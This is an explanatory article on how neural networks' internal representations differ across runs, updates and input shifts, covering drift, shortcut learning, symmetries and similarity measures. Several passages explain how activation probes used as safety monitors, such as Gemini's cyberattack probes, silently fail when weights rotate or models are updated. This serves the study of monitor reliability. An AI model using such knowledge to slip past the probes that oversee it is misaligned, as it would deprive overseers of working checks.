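# How neural networks' internal representations change between training runs and under distribution shift, and what shortcut learning has to do with it

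## What does it mean for a representation to change silently?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, combines them using some of the weights, applies a simple non-linear operation and outputs a new list. The last list is the network's answer, such as the label of an image or a probability for every possible next word. The lists in between are the network's representations. We write $h_l(x;\theta)$ for the representation of an input $x$ at layer $l$ of a network with weights $\theta$. It is a vector, and each of its entries is the activation of one neuron.

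A layer with 4,000 neurons gives every input a position in a 4,000-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. Individual neurons often don't stand for one recognisable thing. Hinton and colleagues discussed in 1986 how a network can spread a concept over many units, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the history from early steps like this to today's language models. A common working hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and that the further an input lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present.

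Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower the network's error, or loss, on a small batch of examples. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in this process, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. Engineers often fine-tune a trained network, which means training it further on a new, usually smaller set of examples to adapt it to another job.

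Developers usually test a trained network on a random part of the data that they held back from training. Because the split is random, the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and the test is called "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, contrast this with an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, whose examples differ systematically from the training data. For a network trained on photographs of cows on grass, photographs of cows on a beach would be an o.o.d. test.

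### Why anyone cares about the layers in between

Much current practice depends on a network's representations as well as its answers. In transfer learning, for example, an engineer takes a network trained on millions of photographs and replaces its last layer with one trained to sort X-rays. This assumes that the earlier layers already extract edges and textures that X-rays also contain.

Researchers also read representations with probes. A probe is a small classifier whose input is an activation vector and whose output is a guess about some property of the original input. In the formal version given in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), one collects vectors $h_i$ with known labels $y_i$ and trains a function $g:\mathbb{R}^d\to\mathcal{Y}$ to minimise a loss $\mathcal{L}(g(h_i),y_i)$, at whichever layer one likes. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, $w\cdot h+b$, and answers yes when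 the sum passes a threshold, so the probe amounts to one direction $w$ in activation space. Between 2016 and 2019, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers used probes to build up a catalogue of what they could extract from a layer's activations: syntactic categories, semantic roles, the length of a sentence. (That a probe can extract something doesn't show that the network uses it.)

Probes are now used in products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing extra to run. Using a language model for the same screening costs more than 10,000 times as much.

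The third use is interpretation. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which neurons and directions represent which concepts and how the network combines them, hoping to predict and control its behavior.

Each of these uses assumes that a pattern still means what it meant when somebody examined it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a frozen probe, one that nobody retrains, uses $w=(1,0)$ to read "this request is harmful" off the first. If further training moves that information to the second neuron and the later layers adjust to match, the network answers as well as before, but the probe still reads the first neuron, which no longer carries the information.

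### Three situations that people run together

"The representation changed" can describe three quite different events:

- Someone trains the same architecture on the same data twice, with seeds A and B, and compares $h_l(x;\theta_A)$ with $h_l(x;\theta_B)$ for the same input. Strictly, nothing changed here. There are two networks, and they differ. This is a run-to-run difference.
- The weights of one network move, and someone compares $h_l(x;\theta_t)$ with $h_l(x;\theta_{t'})$, again for the same input. The two sets of weights may come from two checkpoints of one training run, or from before and after an update such as fine-tuning.
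- The weights stay fixed, but the inputs now come from a different distribution. The function $h_l(\cdot\,;\theta)$ is exactly what it was. The new inputs land in parts of activation space that the training inputs seldom reached, and a direction that tracked some property among the old inputs may not track it there.

If two networks have different weights, one can run the same inputs through both and use the resulting pairs of vectors to try to work out how to translate between their representations. This isn't possible when only the inputs differ, because a new input has no earlier representation to pair with. Retraining a probe then requires new labelled examples, and somebody has to notice that it needs retraining.

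Probes fail both when the network changes and when its inputs change. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a network still in training fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes a test that trains probes on a base model, freezes them, and scores them on activations from fine-tuned or lower-precision versions of that model. Kramár and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the inputs, and found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

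We call a change in representation silent when the usual i.i.d. test score does not show it. For example, two runs differ silently if their representations differ but both score 90%, and an update is silent if it changes the representation but the score is 90% before and after. Changes in how a network represents shifted inputs are always silent, because an i.i.d. test contains no shifted inputs.

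Equal scores are a fairly weak condition, because two networks can score the same and still give different answers. On a test of 1,000 images, two networks can each get 900 right but make their 100 mistakes on entirely different images, so that one is right and the other wrong on 200 of the images. A developer who looks only at the overall score would not see this difference.

### Where the word "drift" comes from

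Neuroscientists coined the term "representational drift" after they became able to track the same neurons for weeks. Rule, O'Leary and Harvey (2019), in *Causes and consequences of representational drift*, use it to mean ongoing change in the neural activity that accompanies a task, without obvious change in behaviour. Their main example is an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues. Mice in a virtual-reality T-maze saw a cue indicating whether to turn left or right, and they chose correctly more than 90% of the time for weeks. Over those weeks, the experimenters imaged several hundred neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, a region the mice need for this task.

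On any one day the neurons fired in a sequence that covered the whole run through the maze, but the neurons that made up the sequence changed over time. Most often a neuron dropped out or joined; less often a neuron stayed active but began to fire most in a different part of the maze. After some weeks the task-related activity had reorganised almost completely, with no measurable effect on the mice's behaviour.

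Neuroscientists measure this in several ways. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* lists falling correlations between a cell's responses on different days, shifts in what a neuron responds to most strongly, neurons gaining or losing their responses, and the declining accuracy of a fixed decoder. A fixed decoder is a classifier fitted to one day's recordings and applied unchanged to later days, like a frozen probe on a neural network. In the piriform cortex, which handles smell, the accuracy of a fixed linear decoder of odours drops to chance after about a month, according to *Representational drift changes the encoding of fast and slow-varying natural scene features* (2023).

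Some neuroscientists doubted that drift was real. The Transmitter's *What 'drifting representations' reveal about the brain* describes a meeting at which five attendees voted that it was mostly a measurement artefact or a product of weak statistics, though by the end nobody definitively held that view. The doubt was reasonable, because an animal never has exactly the same experience twice. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes part of the effect to changes in how the animal takes in a constant stimulus, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Map-making neurons change even in familiar settings, study finds* reports that researchers at Northwestern and Illinois kept the path and surroundings identical and still found different neurons active on each journey.

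Drift is not universal either. Bats flying fixed routes keep very stable spatial responses, and some face-selective neurons in monkeys keep the same preferences for months. It is still unclear what function drift has, if any. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, sharply reduced drift in one part of the mouse hippocampus by inhibiting cells upstream of it. This suggests that other circuits at least partly control drift, and that it is not just noise in the neurons that show it.

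### A definition that works for both brains and machines

van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, offer a definition that covers artificial networks too. A task, for them, is a group of inputs about which the system has to make decisions. Representational drift is a change in the representation of a task without a change in performance on that task, and the change must be non-mean-reverting: it accumulates over time and does not eventually return to where it began.

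In their notation each layer computes $h_l = h_{l-1} * w_l + \epsilon$, where $w_l$ are the connection weights and $\epsilon$ is noise that averages out. Drift is the case in which the weights change so that $\Delta h_l$, the difference between the representations at two times, is not zero, while the inputs $x$ and the outputs $y$ stay the same. (The formula is stricter than the verbal definition. It asks for the same outputs, where the words ask only for the same performance.)

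The definition separates drift from several neighbours:

| | Weights | Representation of a given input | Performance on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning or forgetting | change | changes | rises or falls |
| Representational drift | change | changes and does not return | stays the same |
| Passing noise | stay the same | fluctuates around a fixed value | stays the same |
| Data drift | stay the same | stays the same | may fall, because the inputs are new |

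Engineers call a gradual change in the inputs a deployed system receives "data drift", so it belongs with the fixed-weights situation above. The shared word "drift" causes a lot of confusion. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) explicitly excludes data drift and concept drift (a change in what a concept means), and measures drift in the neuroscientists' sense in a language model whose loss had gone flat.

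Artificial networks are much easier to study than mice in one respect. An experimenter can give two checkpoints exactly the same input, and unless someone has deliberately added randomness, any difference between the resulting vectors must come from the weights. In a brain, the difference could also come from a slow change in how excitable the cells are.

When a network learns one task after another with no precautions, its representations of old tasks change a great deal and its performance on them collapses. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), van der Veldt and colleagues count this as forgetting rather than drift. They trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks and recurrent networks on a set of cognitive tasks, and after each task measured how the networks represented the same held-out inputs. With replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the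 new training, the networks could still perform earlier tasks, but their representation of the first task moved further with every task that followed. Holding that representation in place suppressed the drift but also made new tasks harder to learn, so a developer who wants a network to keep learning may have to accept some drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues see drift as a by-product of balancing old and new learning, not as something that helps by itself.

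Other definitions are broader. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) counts as drift any long-term change in internal representations after loss or behaviour has reached a steady state. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak, in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, divide the period after learning into two phases. During "directed drift", performance is flat but other statistics still change; in their simulations, the share of active neurons slowly fell. During "null drift", those statistics have also settled, and only the roles of individual neurons keep changing. A change that doesn't affect the test score can therefore still show up in a simple count of active neurons.

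### What shortcut learning has to do with it

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails o.o.d. tests that the intended rule would pass. A decision rule is the relationship between a network's inputs and its outputs, so the definition does not involve hidden layers, seeds or drift over time. A network can rely on a shortcut when training ends and never change afterwards.

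Underspecification links the two subjects, meaning that a training recipe can produce many networks that have equal i.i.d. scores but behave differently on other data. In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, shape, size and position all separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons equally well, so no i.i.d. test can reveal which of them a network uses.

Suppose two networks, or two checkpoints of one network, have different representations but the same i.i.d. score. The score doesn't show whether they compute the same output for every possible input. If they do, the difference matters only to people who read or reuse the internal representations, such as someone using a frozen probe. If the decision rule has changed, for example from shape to position, the difference also matters to anyone who uses the network on inputs unlike its training data.

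## How can the representation change while the output stays the same?

A layer affects the rest of the network only through its outgoing weights. If those weights change to compensate for a change in the layer's activations, the network gives the same output for every input. A change of weights that preserves the network's function is called a symmetry, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known ones.

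The simplest way is permutation, which means reordering the neurons in a layer. Swapping neurons 3 and 7, along with the weights into and out of each, leaves the output the same. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

Rescaling neurons can also change the representation without changing the output. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 5 makes its activation five times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 5 cancels the effect. The same is true for any positive factor.

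Linear networks, which have no non-linear step between layers, allow far more. A two-layer linear network computes $y = W_2W_1x$, with hidden representation $h = W_1x$. Take any invertible matrix $Q$ (one that another matrix, $Q^{-1}$, can undo), and replace $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$:

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x = W_2W_1x$$

The output is the same, but the hidden vector is now $Qh$. Depending on $Q$, the hidden space may have rotated, stretched or sheared.

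### A worked example

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Let $W_1$ be the identity matrix and $W_2 = (1, 1)$. The hidden vector is then $(x_1, x_2)$ and the output is $x_1 + x_2$.

Now let $Q$ be a rotation by 90 degrees:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad QW_1x = (-x_2,\; x_1), \qquad W_2Q^{-1} = (-1,\; 1)$$

The output is $(-1)(-x_2) + x_1 = x_1 + x_2$, as before. For the input $(3, 5)$, the hidden vector changes from $(3, 5)$ to $(-5, 3)$, but the output is 8 both times.

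Suppose we fitted a linear probe, $w = (1, 0)$, before the rotation to predict whether $x_1$ is positive, and it was always right. After the rotation, the same probe computes $-x_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and symmetric around zero, the probe is now right only half the time. The information is still there, and a retrained probe with $w = (0, 1)$ is always right.

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so inputs with similar representations still have similar representations afterwards. Other choices of $Q$ may not preserve this similarity. For example, $Q = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ multiplies the first hidden neuron by 10, and $W_2$ becomes $(0.1, 1)$, so the output is still $x_1 + x_2$. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Under this $Q$, the cosine between the hidden vectors for $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ rises from 0.71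 to 0.995, while the cosine for $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ falls from 0.71 to 0.10. Someone who inspected the stretched network would conclude that it treats $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ as nearly the same, even though it still only adds $x_1$ and $x_2$.

The frozen probe still works after the stretch, because $10x_1$ is positive exactly when $x_1$ is. The rotation broke the probe but preserved the similarities, and the stretch did the reverse, so we can't infer from the probe whether the similarities changed, or vice versa.

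If the columns of a matrix $H$ are the hidden vectors for a set of inputs, the similarity matrix $H^\top H$ holds the inner product of every pair. Multiplying each vector by a square matrix $Q$ changes the similarity matrix to $H^\top Q^\top QH$. This equals the original for every possible $H$ only if $Q^\top Q = I$, meaning that $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

### What carries over to real networks

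A non-linear step rules out most choices of $Q$. If each hidden neuron of the toy network has a ReLU, the input $(3, 5)$ still gives hidden activations $(3, 5)$ and output 8 with the original weights. With the rotated weights, the hidden neurons receive $(-5, 3)$, the ReLU turns this into $(0, 3)$, and the output is 3. Permutation and positive rescaling still work because they commute with the ReLU.

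Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, calculated which transformations an architecture allows and compared hidden states across models. Their results suggest that a network's symmetries carry over into its representations. They speculate that this may justify interpretability researchers' common practice of studying individual neurons in ReLU networks rather than arbitrary directions.

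Language models allow even more changes that leave the output the same. Nearly all are transformers, in which each block of layers adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews why one can rotate this vector freely. A block has the form $F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\sigma$ is the non-linear step. If we rotate the stream by $Q$, we can compensate by replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$. The first replacement undoes the rotation before $\sigma$, and the second rotates what the block adds to the stream.

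Normalisation is the only non-linear operation directly on the stream. One common kind, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its size, which a rotation doesn't change. The other, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the entries and so treats one direction as special, but one can rewrite a LayerNorm model as an equivalent RMSNorm model. After that conversion, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), applying any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) to the residual stream yields a functionally equivalent model. A probe on a language model's residual stream can therefore fail in the same way as the toy probe.

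In a transformer's attention layers, which move information between words, even invertible matrices that are not rotations can change the representation without changing the output. Zhao and colleagues show that a transformation of the "query" vectors can be cancelled by an inverse transformation of the "key" vectors, because attention scores depend only on inner products between queries and keys.

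### All the solutions of a linear network

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out exactly how much freedom this leaves in two-layer linear networks trained to minimise mean squared error. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, every local minimum is also a global minimum. The sets of weights at these minima form a continuous surface in weight space, called the solution manifold.

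The $Q$-transformation doesn't produce every solution on this surface. Braun and colleagues split the input space into directions that matter for the task, directions that vary in the data but don't matter, and directions that never occur in the data. The hidden layer can also represent the irrelevant directions, as long as $W_2$ cancels them. The weights on unobserved directions can take any value. If $x_2$ is always zero in training and the target is $x_1$, then $y = x_1$ and $y = x_1 + 7x_2$ both fit the training data perfectly.

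They then distinguish four classes of solution. Here $X$ is the matrix of training inputs and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries.

| Class | Quantity at its minimum, among all solutions | Hidden representation of the training inputs | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | none | almost arbitrary | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | almost arbitrary | almost arbitrary |
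| Minimum representation-norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | unique up to rotation or reflection | unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | unique up to rotation or reflection | unique |

The least-squares condition selects $y = x_1$ over $y = x_1 + 7x_2$, but it constrains only the overall map. The two layers can still divide that map in many ways, so the hidden layer can take almost any form that preserves the information $W_2$ needs. In the last two classes, the training data completely determine the similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific and the others task-agnostic.

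Braun and colleagues illustrate this with 16 items in a hierarchy. A pea, for example, is a living thing, a plant and a vegetable. The inputs are random vectors, the targets list which categories each item belongs to, and the hidden layer has 16 neurons, so the activations for all the items form a 16-by-16 grid. They found a solution in which this grid is a picture of an elephant. The network solves the task optimally, yet its similarity matrix does not reflect the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, the similarity matrix does reflect it, and items that are close in the hierarchy have similar representations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the similarity matrix reflects both the hierarchy and chance resemblances between the input vectors.

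Even the last two classes leave the rotation free, so a frozen probe can fail there too. Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to a hidden layer and then moved the network's weights in a random walk along the solution manifold. The output stayed the same while the decoder quickly got worse.

In the minimum weight-norm solution for the toy network, the hidden vector is about $0.84\,(x_1 + x_2)\,r$, where $r$ is any unit vector. The two hidden neurons therefore encode only the sum $x_1 + x_2$. The inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have identical representations, so no probe can recover $x_1$. If the inputs are independent and have the same symmetric distribution, the best possible probe for the sign of $x_1$ is right 75% of the time, whereas a retrained probe on the original network was always right. Task-specific representations are easier to compare partly because they lack information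 the task doesn't need, but that information may be what someone wants to probe for.

### What favours a task-specific representation?

Braun and colleagues tested whether good networks end up with task-specific representations because these work better, using several definitions of "better".

Neither performance on new data nor robustness to input noise favours them. Test error and sensitivity to input noise depend only on the product $W_2W_1$, so both are the same for all networks that share it. Random input noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds an expected error of $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$, which is smallest for least-squares solutions, and those allow almost any representation.

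Noise in the weights is different because it affects each layer separately. A random error in $W_2$ changes the output in proportion to the activations it multiplies, and a random error in $W_1$ reaches the output through $W_2$. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error grows with $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$, and only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this. In the stretched toy network, for independent inputs with variance 1, the mean squared length of the hidden vector is 101, compared with 2 in the original. The same random errors in $W_2$ therefore cause about fifty times as much squared error as in the original, although errors in $W_1$ cause only about half as much.

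If separately trained networks, or networks and brains, have similar representations, the reason may be some pressure towards robust or small weights. Braun and colleagues call this pressure an inductive bias, a preference built into the way a system learns, and warn against assuming it without justification.

### Beyond linear networks

Nobody has a complete description of the solution manifold for general non-linear networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then found weights that turned the hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, while keeping the network's predicted digit the same for every training image.

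A network can keep predicting the same digits while its confidence and its answers to other images change, so the experimenters also tried changes that preserve the function exactly: rescaling neurons, duplicating neurons while halving their outgoing weights, and adding "nuisance" neurons with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. These changes were enough to produce a task-agnostic similarity matrix. As in the linear theory, they made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights but not to noise in the images. Duplication did the least harm because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

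Another change altered only the weights on input directions that never occur in the training data, such as a pixel that is always blank. This didn't raise the error on clean images, but it did on noisy ones. Zhao and colleagues distinguish such data-dependent symmetries from true ones. A data-dependent symmetry connects networks that give the same outputs on a given set of data but may differ on other inputs, so an i.i.d. test can't distinguish it from a true symmetry.

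Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, proved part of this for networks with one non-linear hidden layer. The similarity matrix is a sum with one term for each neuron. You can add neurons that have no net effect on the output and, in ReLU networks, scale them up until they dominate the sum. This can give a network nearly the same similarity matrix as another network that computes something entirely different.

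The range of possible similarity matrices grows with the number of spare neurons, meaning those beyond what the function needs. When the inputs compared are few relative to their dimension, as with 100 photographs of thousands of pixels each, a wide enough ReLU network can compute the same function with a similarity matrix whose correlation with any reference matrix is arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 100 images, 4,949 spare neurons would be enough. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights again leaves only one possible similarity matrix. Theiss and colleagues don't claim to have covered every change that preserves the function, and they don't treat deeper networks.

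The last hidden layer of a classifier or language model is less free to change while the output stays the same. Such a model computes its probabilities from inner products between the last hidden vector and one vector per label or word. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known theorem that if two such models give identical probabilities for every input, and their label or word vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map connects their last hidden layers. A retrained linear probe would then work equally well on both.

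However, this holds only when the probabilities are exactly identical. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close even when no linear map connects their last layers. When a model is nearly certain that a picture shows a truck, every other label has a tiny probability, so which labels are next to truck in the hidden space has almost no effect on the output. They saw something similar in two training runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other. However, they had limited the last hidden layer to two dimensions, which leaves few ways to arrange ten clusters, and the two networks' probabilities were not especially close. For earlier layers, there is no comparable theorem even when the outputs match exactly.

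### Which solution does training find?

The theorems so far establish which solutions exist, and Braun and colleagues' results assume no particular training method. An elephant-shaped representation is possible, but they had to search for it. Before that search, their MNIST network, trained in the ordinary way from small initial weights, had a task-specific representation.

In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) study which minima training reaches in deep linear networks. At almost all the minima they consider, representations don't match across networks. If training takes infinitely small, noiseless steps, the quantity $W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top$ never changes, so the final representation depends on the initial weights. Ordinary training takes larger steps on random batches of examples, which acts roughly like a penalty on large gradients. In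 their model, all minima of the penalised loss have the same representation up to rotation and scale. This no longer holds with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, because the representation then depends on how the inputs are encoded.

So even for linear networks, the answer depends on details of the training method, and for non-linear ones it has to be found by experiment. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) trained thousands of recurrent networks, which process inputs one step at a time, on memory and decision-making tasks. Networks that performed equally well could have very different internal solutions.

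## How are two representations compared?

Suppose we train two networks by the same recipe and want to know whether a layer represents images the same way in both. We run the same $n$ images through both networks and record the layer's activations in two matrices, $X$ for the first network and $Y$ for the second, with one row per image and one column per neuron. As is usual, we centre each column by subtracting its mean before comparing the matrices.

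Subtracting $X$ from $Y$ tells us little, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary and the layers may not even be equally wide. A useful measure should ignore that order, and the harder question is what else it should overlook. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to one of the representations never changes the score. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list the six families of transformations that researchers usually consider:

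- reordering the neurons
- rotations and reflections (just "rotations" from here on)
- uniform scaling, which multiplies everything by one positive number
- shifts, which add the same vector to every activation vector
- all invertible linear maps, including unequal stretches
- affine maps, which combine an invertible linear map with a shift

The more transformations a measure is invariant to, the fewer differences it can detect.

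In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued that a similarity measure shouldn't ignore every invertible linear map, even though the next layer's weights can undo such a map, partly because a measure that does so needs many inputs. With three inputs and two neurons, for example, each network's activations form a triangle in the plane. An affine map can turn any triangle into any other, so an affine-invariant measure can't tell them apart. More generally, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the activations have full rank, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score whatever the networks represent, so 4,000 images would be too few for a layer with 4,000 neurons.

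The other reason is that gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching some directions more than others affects what a network learns. Kornblith and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that stays the same under rotation and uniform scaling but changes under unequal stretching.

### Comparing which inputs are alike

Two representations can be compared without matching their neurons, by comparing the similarities between inputs in each. The similarity matrices in the previous section use inner products, but the entries can also be distances or correlations. Neuroscientists call these representational similarity matrices and use them to compare brains with each other and with models. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) involves computing a matrix for each system and then correlating the entries of the two matrices, often by rank. Rotating,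 shifting or uniformly scaling a representation doesn't change the score if the entries are Euclidean distances.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed, uses inner products. The two similarity matrices are $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, and CKA is the cosine between them if we treat each as one long vector. An equivalent formula is quicker to compute when there are many inputs:

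$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it has the same invariances as RSA with distances.

Take four inputs whose representations are the points $(\pm1,\pm1)$. Then $X^\top X$ is 4 times the identity matrix, and its norm is $4\sqrt2\approx5.657$. If $Y$ is a rotated copy of $X$, both the numerator and the denominator are 32, so CKA is 1. If $Y$ is a copy stretched by $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$, then $Y^\top X=\mathrm{diag}(40,4)$ and $Y^\top Y=\mathrm{diag}(400,4)$, so

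$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{40^2+4^2}{5.657\times400.02}=\frac{1616}{2262.9}\approx0.71$$

Dividing the first column by 10 recovers $X$ exactly, so the stretched copy has lost no information. Deleting the second neuron from $X$ destroys everything the layer encoded about the second coordinate, yet CKA with the original is 0.707, almost the same as the 0.714 for the stretched copy. If we delete the second neuron from the stretched copy instead, CKA between the copy before and after deletion is 0.99995. This is because CKA weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and in the stretched copy the second neuron has only a hundredth of the first one's variance.

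Nearest-neighbour measures compare only local structure. For each input, one finds its $k$ nearest neighbours in each representation, counts how many appear on both lists, and averages over inputs. Some versions divide the count by $k$. Others divide it by the number of inputs on either list, so two lists of ten that share five inputs score 0.5 the first way and 0.33 the second. Rotating or uniformly scaling a representation doesn't change the score, because the order of distances stays the same. Shifting it doesn't either, if one uses Euclidean distance.

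### Aligning the representations first

Other measures are based on the best match between the two activation spaces. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first network's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average correlation across pairs. CCA is invariant to all affine maps, so it gives the stretched copy a score of 1.

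CCA counts all pairs of directions equally, even those along which the activations barely vary, which may be mostly noise. SVCCA first discards the directions with the least variance, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to pairs that account for more of the activity. As a result, neither variant is invariant to all linear maps.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten small image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for average CCA. But all the measures did reasonably well on transformers.

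Orthogonal Procrustes distance asks how close one representation can get to the other by rotation alone:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2$$

Rotating a representation doesn't change this distance, but stretching it does. Researchers usually scale both matrices to norm 1 first, so uniform scaling has no effect either and the distance falls between 0 and 2.

One can also predict $Y$ from $X$ by linear regression and report the share of variance explained. This score can be high even when the networks compute different functions. For example, if the hidden layers of two linear networks both retain the whole input, regression predicts each layer perfectly from the other. In simulations, Braun and colleagues found that the score depended mainly on which class of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

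Principal subspace angles suit two checkpoints of one network, because each neuron in one checkpoint corresponds to the same neuron in the other. The method finds the $k$ directions along which the activations vary most at each checkpoint and measures the angles between the two subspaces they span. Shifting or uniformly scaling the representations doesn't change the angles, and neither does rotating both together, but rotating only one can. In the stretched example, the main direction is the first axis. Rotating the representation by 90 degrees moves that direction to the second axis, so the angle is 90 degrees even though CKA between the original and rotated representations is 1.

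Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. An engineer connects the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B through a small new layer, and trains only that layer. If the combined network is about as accurate as B, A's representation contains what B's later layers need. Transforming A's representation in a way that the new layer can undo doesn't change the result.

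Almudévar and Ortega (2026) show in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* why one should stitch in both directions. A layer's input can always be stitched into its output, because the layer itself does the conversion. The reverse usually fails, because the layer has discarded information. They divide the stitched accuracy by the original accuracy in each direction and take the lower result. The score also depends on the kind of stitching layer, since a non-linear layer may connect representations that a linear one can't.

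Stitching can hide a shortcut. In the earlier example of stars and moons, suppose network A encodes only position and network B's later layers use shape. Position and shape both predict the label perfectly in the training data, so a stitching layer can learn to convert A's encoding of position into the encoding of shape that B uses, and the combined network still performs well on i.i.d. test data.

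For the four points, the main measures give:

| Measure | Changes to one representation that don't affect it | Rotated copy | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (distances, rank correlation) | rotation, uniform scaling, shift | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform scaling, shift | 1 | 0.71 |
| Shared neighbours, $k=2$ | rotation, uniform scaling, shift | 1 | 1 |
| Average CCA | any affine map | 1 | 1 |
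| Procrustes distance, norms set to 1 | rotation, uniform scaling, shift | 0 | 0.45 |
| Stitching with an affine layer | any affine map | full accuracy | full accuracy |

### Do similarity scores predict behaviour?

A CKA of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what differences in behaviour go with it. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed a way to check how closely a similarity measure tracks behaviour. They collected networks that differed in some known way and used the most accurate one on a given test as the reference. For every other network, they measured how far its accuracy and its representation were from the reference's. They computed the rank correlation between these two differences, which is 1 if both rank the networks in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

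Ding and colleagues first tried two simpler checks on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The first compared layers within one network and across networks trained with different seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. In the second check, they deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance, until the distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. CKA was not sensitive enough to these deletions, and exceeded that threshold only once 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe for whether a sentence is positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance exceeded its threshold at about 85% of directions, when the probe's accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, when it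 was 75%.

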